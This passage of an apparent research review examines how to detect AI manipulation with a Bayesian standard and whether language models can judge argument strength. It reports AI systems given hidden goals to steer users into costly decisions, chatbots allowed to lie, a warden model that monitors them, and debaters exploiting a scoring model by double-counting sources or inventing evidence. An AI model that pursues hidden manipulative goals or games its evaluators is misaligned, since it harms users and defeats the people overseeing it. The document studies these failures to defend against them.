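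A simpler detector would search a transcript for named fallacies and pressure tactics. It would need no probabilities, could run during the conversation, and could show the listener what it had found. But good arguments often have the same form as textbook fallacies, and a speaker can mislead people without using any of them.

Suppose one message about investment funds says that Fund A beat the market in 2019, 2021 and 2024. Another says that an adviser with a good record expects Fund B to lose money, and that a large loss could delay the listener's retirement. A fallacy detector might flag the second message as an appeal to authority and an appeal to fear, although the message gives a decent reason for caution. The detector would pass the first message even if Fund A had lost to the market in every other year.

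The experiments also suggest that a detector of this kind would often check for the wrong things. Stafford points out that Lin and colleagues' chatbots used politeness and evidence more than any other strategies. Moore and colleagues scored their chatbot's messages for logic, emotion and attempts to build the speaker's credibility. Beliefs changed less when there was more credibility-building, both in 32 conversations and in a set of 750 debates. Neither logic nor emotion had a clear effect. These results are correlational, and the one for the 32 conversations was only just significant.

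Sometimes the transcript doesn't show the influence. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied groups of AI agents and found that many of their changes of belief did not show up in their messages. If the same is true of people, detecting this influence would require asking them what they believe.

### An AI adviser for the listener

The best evidence for a detector based on tactics comes from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). A warden is a second language model that reads a conversation as it happens and can privately advise the user. It can't block messages or see the other model's private reasoning. Its instructions were to look for false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt, suspicious claims, and pressure that grows when the user resists.

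In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions while talking to an AI system: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to pitch, and which files a coding assistant could read. In two of the four, the system had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to choose a fund with a high broker's fee. In half the conditions, a weaker model, called a warden, monitored the system.

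| Decision | Effect of the warden on the hidden goal's success rate |
|---|---|
| Investment | −45 points |
| File access | −39 points |
| Business plan | −38 points |
| Hiring | −19 points (not significant) |

Overall, the system achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. In simulations where AI models replaced the users, adding a warden reduced the rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even a warden no more capable than the model it protected reduced the rate to 13.5%. Hidden goals succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could only announce a risk level and not explain it.

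These effects are large, but the experiment measured decisions rather than beliefs. Measuring decisions helps catch pressure, which the excess shift misses. It also means that the experiment defined manipulation by the system's hidden goal. If the system had argued for the worse fund using only fair arguments and the user had chosen it, the researchers would have counted that as a success for the adversary.

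The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the system had no hidden goal, users with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In two conversations, the warden objected when an honest system did what a good adviser would do. In one, about investment, the system recommended the fund with the best expected return, and the warden objected that it kept emphasising that fund and had asked a leading question. In the other, about hiring, the warden objected when the system raised doubts about a candidate just after the user had expressed a preference for them.

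A Bayesian warden would check whether the facts supported the emphasis. The payoffs showed that the recommended fund was the best, so a shift towards it was warranted. The candidate's profile determined whether the doubts about the candidate were fair. In both cases the information needed to avoid the false alarm was available, but the warden's list of tactics focused it on the style of the advice.

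The harm from false alarms depends on how common manipulation is. In the experiment, half the conversations were manipulative. If only 10 in 1,000 were, and the warden had the same effects, it would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the warden would do more good than harm only when more than about one in five conversations were manipulative. If falling for manipulation were ten times as bad, the threshold would be about one in forty.

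This calculation slightly undervalues the warden. Users who refused an honest request for access to a folder often offered to send the specific files instead, which took them very little effort. The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain in a study of this size. Still, a warden that runs in every conversation would need to raise far fewer false alarms than this one.

### Following belief through a conversation

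A warden that knew how the user's belief was changing could tell which messages had an effect. Moore and colleagues collected this kind of data with a system called PersuasionTrace. In 255 conversations, usually of four turns, GPT-5 debated a claim with people in the US, such as that social media are making people stupid. It argued for the side the person had leaned against, and its instructions allowed it to lie. After each of its messages, the person said how much they agreed with the claim.

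Of 84 people, 44 barely moved (an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) and 40 moved a lot (0.44). The second group moved mostly at the start, then drifted partly back. The researchers set their method to find two groups, so there may really be a continuous range, but the early jump is important for detecting manipulation.

Suppose a listener starts at 50%, jumps to 80% after the first message and ends at 67%. If the argument had a ratio of 2, the final excess is zero, but the excess after the first message was 1 unit. A before-and-after comparison would miss this temporary excess, even though a salesperson who asked for a signature right after the first message would benefit from it.

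Moore and colleagues also built a Bayesian network that simulates how people respond. For each claim under discussion, it contains about three or four related beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each message into separate points and scores them. A point in the persuader's favour then changes the odds on a related belief by

likelihood ratio = 1 + (φ / 3) × r × 2(p − 0.5)

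Here φ is the point's rhetorical force, r is its relevance to the belief, and p is how strongly it supports the persuader's goal. A point with φ = 1.5, r = 0.8 and p = 0.9 has a ratio of 1.32.

This ratio measures persuasiveness, whereas the excess shift requires a ratio that measures strength. The force φ depends on the simulated person's weaknesses, so an emotional message has a higher ratio for someone who responds to emotion. If the network predicted perfectly how far a frightening story would move somebody, their belief would match the prediction even if the story contained no evidence. To detect manipulation, researchers would have to replace φ with an estimate of how much evidence each point provides.

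It is also unclear whether the network imitates people well. An AI judge gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, about the same as real people's (80) and well above those of an ordinary language model playing the listener (65). But when the researchers compared each simulation with what similar people had come to believe, the average errors were nearly identical (0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary model).

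One of their tests doesn't require estimating argument strength. They had a simple program repeat in every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. The program was assigned its side, so its assertions had a likelihood ratio of 1 and any movement towards that side was excess. The ordinary language models moved more in response to this program than to GPT-5's arguments, and in one case a model's belief changed from 2.7% to 92%, a shift of 8.7 units. The Bayesian network moved less in response to the repetition than to the arguments. Nobody has reported the same test with people in PersuasionTrace, but it would be easy to run and would show how far repetition alone moves them.

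### What a detector could catch today

The easiest manipulation to catch is a false claim that someone can check, and AI fact-checkers already do this fairly well. A detector could also catch omissions where a complete record exists, such as a fund's returns for every year. It could also flag heavy pressure with no evidence behind it, because a likelihood ratio near 1 is much easier to recognise than the difference between ratios of 4 and 8.

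To detect manipulation, a Bayesian standard would need the listener's probability before and after each message, and some idea of what the listener already knew, since repeating a known fact adds no evidence. It would also require information about what the speaker left out and whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the claim were false. Someone would also have to estimate the likelihood ratio, which a language model may or may not be able to do.

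Uncertainty about that ratio would produce many false alarms. The newspaper report of the fusion record had a ratio between 3.5 and 18. A reader who went from 50% to 90% after seeing it would have an excess between −1.0 and +1.4 units, so we couldn't say whether they had moved too far or not far enough.

People's answers are also inconsistent. If each answer varies randomly by about 1 unit, the difference between two answers varies by about 1.4 units, and a detector that flagged every excess above 2 would flag about 8% of conversations in which the listener had responded perfectly. A listener might also remember a relevant fact halfway through, and the detector would attribute the resulting shift to the speaker.

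These problems are much less serious when the detector compares chatbots instead of judging single conversations. Suppose a company randomly assigns 800 people to talk to either the old or new version of a chatbot, and both versions argue for the same claims. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 2 units, the company could detect a difference of about 0.3 units between the versions' average shifts. Experts would then compare the evidence each version gave, including what it left out. They wouldn't need to know exactly how strong either case was, because an error that affected both estimates equally would cancel out. If the new version moved people further with evidence that was no stronger, the company would have good reason to suspect that the update made the chatbot more manipulative.

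## Can a language model apply the Bayesian standard?

A long debate can contain dozens of claims, and no human judge has time to estimate a likelihood ratio for each. A language model could produce the estimates in minutes. To do this well, it would have to find the claims, work out how they bear on one another, estimate probabilities and do the arithmetic. Researchers have tested models on versions of all four tasks.

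### A four-claim argument, step by step

Suppose a debater argues that the fusion reactor set its record and gives three pieces of evidence: the laboratory announced it, a newspaper reported it, and a visiting team's detectors counted about as many neutrons as 59 megajoules of fusion would produce. A model could score this argument as follows.

1. Extract the claims. There are four here: the conclusion and three reasons for it.
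2. Link them in a Bayesian network. An arrow runs from one claim to another if the truth of the first directly affects the probability of the second. Arrows run from the record to the announcement and to the neutron count. The newspaper got its story from the laboratory, so its arrow comes from the announcement.
3. Estimate how probable each reason is, both if the claim it depends on is true and if that claim is false.
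4. Compute the probability of the conclusion.

The table gives invented estimates for the third step.

| Reason | Depends on | Probability if that is true | Probability if that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory announced a record | The record | 90% | 10% |
| A newspaper reported it | The announcement | 90% | 2% |
| Detectors counted the expected neutrons | The record | 80% | 20% |

The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the neutron count a ratio of 4. A judge who starts at a probability of one in three, or odds of 1/2, should reach odds of 1/2 × 9 × 4, or 18 to 1, which is about 95%. The newspaper report adds no further evidence, because it is 90% likely once the laboratory has made its announcement, whether or not the record is real. If the model treated the report as independent evidence, it would give it a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 and put the probability of the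 conclusion at 99.3%.

A network also reduces the number of estimates needed. Four claims can be true or false in 16 combinations, so a full description takes 15 probabilities, but this network needs only seven. A network of 20 claims in which each reason depends on one other claim needs 39, while a full description needs more than a million.

The calculation assumes that the judge has checked all three reasons. If the judge has only the debater's word for one of them, the network must also include the claim that the debater asserted it, with probabilities that reflect the debater's reliability.

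### What an argument adds to what the judge knows

NormAN, a program by Assaad, Fuchs, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, uses networks like this to simulate people exchanging arguments (*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, 2023). One of its networks connects lung cancer with smoking, bronchitis, shortness of breath, chest X-rays and other facts about a patient. The program first sets whether the patient has cancer, then draws the other facts at random using the network's probabilities. Each patient's smoking status, for example, becomes an argument for cancer if they smoke and against it if they don't. The network and the facts together determine which arguments are available and how strong they are.

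Each simulated person computes the probability of cancer from all the facts they have heard. Hearing a fact again doesn't change the probability, because the calculation already includes it. A new fact can also change the probability less than it would on its own. Tuberculosis also causes positive X-rays, so in this network a positive X-ray is no evidence of cancer if the simulated person already knows the patient has tuberculosis.

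The argument about the reactor works the same way. A judge who hears about the newspaper first should give it a ratio of 7.5 and then give the announcement a ratio of only 1.2. In the opposite order, the announcement should get 9 and the newspaper 1. The combined ratio is 9 in either order, so a score for a single argument means little without a record of what the judge had already heard.

Under one of NormAN's rules, people share the argument with the most impact, which Assaad and colleagues measure by how far that argument alone would move someone who had heard no others. The newspaper report therefore counts as raising the probability of the record by 46 percentage points, even for a listener who had just read the laboratory's announcement. A model scoring a debate should instead measure how far each argument would move someone who had heard everything before it.

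### Can models build the network?

The simulated people in NormAN all have an accurate Bayesian network of their world, but in a real debate someone has to build one. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes a program that extracts the arguments from a debate and estimates their strength and how strongly they affect each other. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes using language models to propose how the variables in a Bayesian network are linked, with or without data.

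Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closest to the whole procedure in *ANCHOR*. In their system, a language model lists factors that could favour either of two outcomes, picks out those that apply to a particular case, groups related factors under shared causes and estimates the probabilities. Ordinary software then computes the result. They tested the system on everyday scenarios by asking which of two extra facts supported an outcome more, or whether both supported it equally. Using the model Qwen2.5-72B, the system matched human judgements with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.606. The same model scored 0.470 when it stated probabilities without the procedure, and guessing would score 0.333. The procedure helps, but the system still disagreed with people in roughly four cases out of ten.

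ANCHOR also converts the model's probability for an outcome given each factor directly into a likelihood ratio, which would be risky in a debate. This conversion is correct only if the model's probabilities assume even prior odds. Suppose the model assigns the outcome a 90% probability before it is given any factors, and is then given three irrelevant ones. It might output 90% each time, and the system would give each factor a ratio of 9, for a combined ratio of 729. This would count the model's prior as evidence three times. To avoid this, the system could prompt the model for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and then for its probability if the claim is false.

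### Can they do the calculation?

Current models can do the Bayesian arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models all the probabilities they needed to identify a protein from experiments. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. When models could reason in writing first, their answers were nearly exact.

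In a harder version, the answer had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but, without a way to run code, made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. A debate scorer should therefore use software for the final calculation.

Filbry and colleagues also found that models' answers contradict each other across chats. The researchers asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 95% or above 90% with critics. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B's in one out of 30.

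When a language model scores a debate, asking for each estimate in a separate chat would stop the model from adjusting its estimates to suit the side it favours, but would make them less consistent. One solution is to collect the estimates separately, have software check them for contradictions, and ask the model again about any it finds.

### Can they tell how much evidence is worth?

Unlike the protein worlds, a debate doesn't come with probabilities. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, adjusted their confidence sensibly to different kinds of evidence. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

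| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| A true passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| The true passage, plus contradictions of half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| A passage that contradicts the true one | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| An irrelevant passage | 86.1% | 70% |
| The right answer reached by a guess or bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88% |

True evidence made the model more confident, as it should. An irrelevant passage lowered its confidence by six points, when it should have made no difference. A debater might therefore weaken an opponent's case with such a judge by adding irrelevant material. The model often adopted answers that came with bad reasons, though its confidence didn't rise. The contradictions in the mixed passage also had almost no effect on it. The model may have known enough science to tell which sentences were true, but that knowledge wouldn't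 help it on an unfamiliar subject.

A weakness of the experiment is that each model reported its confidence in its current answer, even if that answer had changed. On maths problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. A model that believes a misleading solution and switches to that solution's answer should be more confident in its new answer, so the mistake was believing the solution rather than becoming more confident.

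A model can also give the right probability while acting as if it has seen more or less evidence than it has. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 32 in 64 should both expect heads half the time, but the next few tosses should change the first person's estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how much evidence a model acts as if it has seen. They showed nine open-weight models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as totals, then added 16 more and measured how much the models' estimates changed.

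The models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they saw the record, and of 9 to 151 when they saw the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. If the first 64 tosses include 32 heads and the next 16 include 12, the estimated chance of heads should rise from 50% to 55%. A model that treats the 64 tosses as 9 would raise it to 65%, and one that treats them as 151 would raise it only to 52%. In a debate, such a model might give fifty studies very different weight depending on whether the debater listed them or summarized them in a sentence.

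Writing out the reasoning largely fixed this. Three of the models wrote down the totals before answering, and then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the record or the summary. When they miscounted, their answers followed the wrong totals they had written. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms close to the correct weight, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. These results are encouraging for the best models, but coin tosses are far easier to weigh than an expert's opinion.

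Training can help too. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied small models that recommended flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer. A model trained on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with that Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the user's actual choices. The right answer sometimes goes against the evidence available at the time, so training a judge only on right answers gives it a noisier signal about how to weigh evidence.

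### Can they recognise a strong argument?

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared the rankings with those of a formal system called QuAD, which raises an argument's score for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one. On short debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a simple prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The correlation was lower on the longer acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, at 0.33 for an act with 39 arguments and 0.28 for one with 33.

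These results show that the models had trouble tracking which argument answered which, a skill they would need for linking claims. The results are much weaker evidence about how well the models judge argument strength, because QuAD doesn't take content into account and the researchers gave every argument the same starting score. If someone objects that a book can't be in the library because the moon is made of cheese, QuAD counts this as a real attack, so a model that correctly ignored the objection would be marked down.

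Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used human judgements instead. Twelve open-weight models compared pairs of arguments from a set of 1,271 that crowdworkers had already compared for logic, rhetoric and helpfulness in resolving a disagreement. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, reached a kappa of 0.493, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its overall rankings correlated with the crowdworkers' at between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the measure. Only one person had judged each pair, so we don't know how well two people would agree, or whether a kappa of 0.493 is poor or about as high as anyone could get.

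Models seem less swayed than people by who wrote an argument. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written, 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 when they had no label. The labels did not reliably change the models' ratings.

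The models disagreed about the comments themselves, however.

| Model | Comments without a fallacy | Comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 |

Gemini separated fallacies from other arguments most sharply, but that doesn't show that it applies the Bayesian standard best. The fallacies included slippery slopes and appeals to authority and to the majority, which can be good arguments. A model that marked down every argument of these types would do well on this test but badly on Hahn and Oaksford's examples.

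Rhetoric sways models. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasive techniques, such as appeals to emotion and authority, on models that graded solutions to maths problems. The techniques influenced the grades, although they had no bearing on whether a solution was correct. Combining techniques influenced the grades more, and changing the grader's instructions removed only part of the effect.

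### Advising a judge

The safest use of these estimates is probably to show them to a human judge, who can reject them. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda, suggests linking the steps of an AI system's reasoning into a graph, partly so that people can examine the reasoning more easily. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) already does something similar with a simpler formula than Bayes' theorem. A model produces arguments for and against a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and gives each argument a score. The program uses these scores to compute a final confidence in the claim, and users can add their own arguments.

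A judge can also use a network to find which estimate is most worth checking. In the reactor example, if the laboratory would have announced a false record 30% of the time instead of 10%, the final probability falls from 95% to 86%. If the detectors would have given a false count 40% of the time instead of 20%, it falls only to 90%, so a judge with time for one check should look into how honest the laboratory has been in the past.

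Judges may trust the model's probability too much, just as the freelancers became more confident in an AI system's wrong answers after following its research advice. Judges could record their own probability before seeing the model's, and the model could give a range. For the reactor argument, that range would be 75% to 95% if both of those false alarm rates are uncertain.

### Auditing verdicts

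A model could instead score debates after the judges have decided, and send an expert the cases where its probability differs most from the judge's. Suppose judges get 200 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and this audit flags 60% of the wrong verdicts and 15% of the right ones. Experts would review 240 debates and find 120 of the 200 errors, compared with about 48 if the 240 debates were chosen at random. An audit can therefore be useful even if the model's estimates are fairly rough.

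An audit can also include checks that a live adviser might not have time for, such as looking up every source or building the network several times with different models. Researchers could test its reliability on debates with known answers, where about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely should be true. It will miss errors that the auditing model shares with the judge, which is a reason to use a different model for the audit.

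Jurors who become more certain after talking may simply have learned more, so auditors should be careful about counting this as a mistake. In Assaad and colleagues' simulations, groups that leaned one way before a discussion tended to lean further that way afterwards, although every member reasoned perfectly. Each member had started with only some of the evidence, and the evidence as a whole favoured one side.

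### Rewarding debaters for strong arguments

The most ambitious use would be to train debaters on the computed strength of their arguments instead of on whether they win. This would address the problem that debate rewards persuasion. A debater would get credit for a strong argument even if the judge failed to follow it, and would get no credit for a weak argument just because the judge liked it.

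But a debater trained this way would learn to produce arguments that the model overrates. Suppose a debater's possible arguments have an average strength of 1 unit on the base-2 log scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's estimates have random errors with the same standard deviation. If the debater tries 100 arguments and keeps the one with the highest score, that argument will score about 4.5 units on average but have a true strength of only about 2.8, so it will be stronger than a typical argument but also overrated. Averaging several estimates would reduce the random errors but not systematic ones.

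A debater could exploit errors particular to Bayesian networks. The debater in the reactor example could present the laboratory's announcement as three separate reasons: the director confirmed the record, the press office published it, and the official log lists it. If the model treated these as independent, it would multiply three likelihood ratios of 9 and get 729 instead of 9. A debater could also make the evidence sound almost impossible to explain if the claim were false. If that persuaded the model to lower the probability of seeing the evidence under a false claim from 1% to 0.1%, the argument would score ten times as high. Inventing evidence would be the most effective tactic unless the sources were checked.

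Training would also use the estimates where they are least reliable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. When one model had written all the answers, as happens in training, judges were about three times as inconsistent as when the answers came from models of very different ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these harder cases. Having the judge write down its criteria first reduced this kind of inconsistency by 16%, and panels of models improved results by up to 15%, so neither comes close to removing the problem.

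Some checks don't require knowing the right answer. If a debater repeats a point in different words, the total score should stay the same. An argument with a ratio of 8 for one answer should have a ratio of 1/8 when the model scores it for the other. Researchers could rewrite speeches to test for both. They could also cap the score of any single argument so that one bad estimate can't decide a debate. The opponent can also help by pointing out that two reasons have the same source or by challenging a probability, as in prover-estimator debate.

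Other checks compare the scores with something outside the model. Researchers could include debates about invented evidence with known error rates, like the trial about faulty valves, and see whether the scores drift above the correct ratios during training. They could also have experts estimate the strength of a random sample of arguments every few weeks. Qiu and colleagues recommend similar regular audits for ANCHOR, and say it must resist adversarial inputs before it is used where the stakes are high. At least one of these checks should not count toward the reward, because debaters will learn to pass any test that affects their score.
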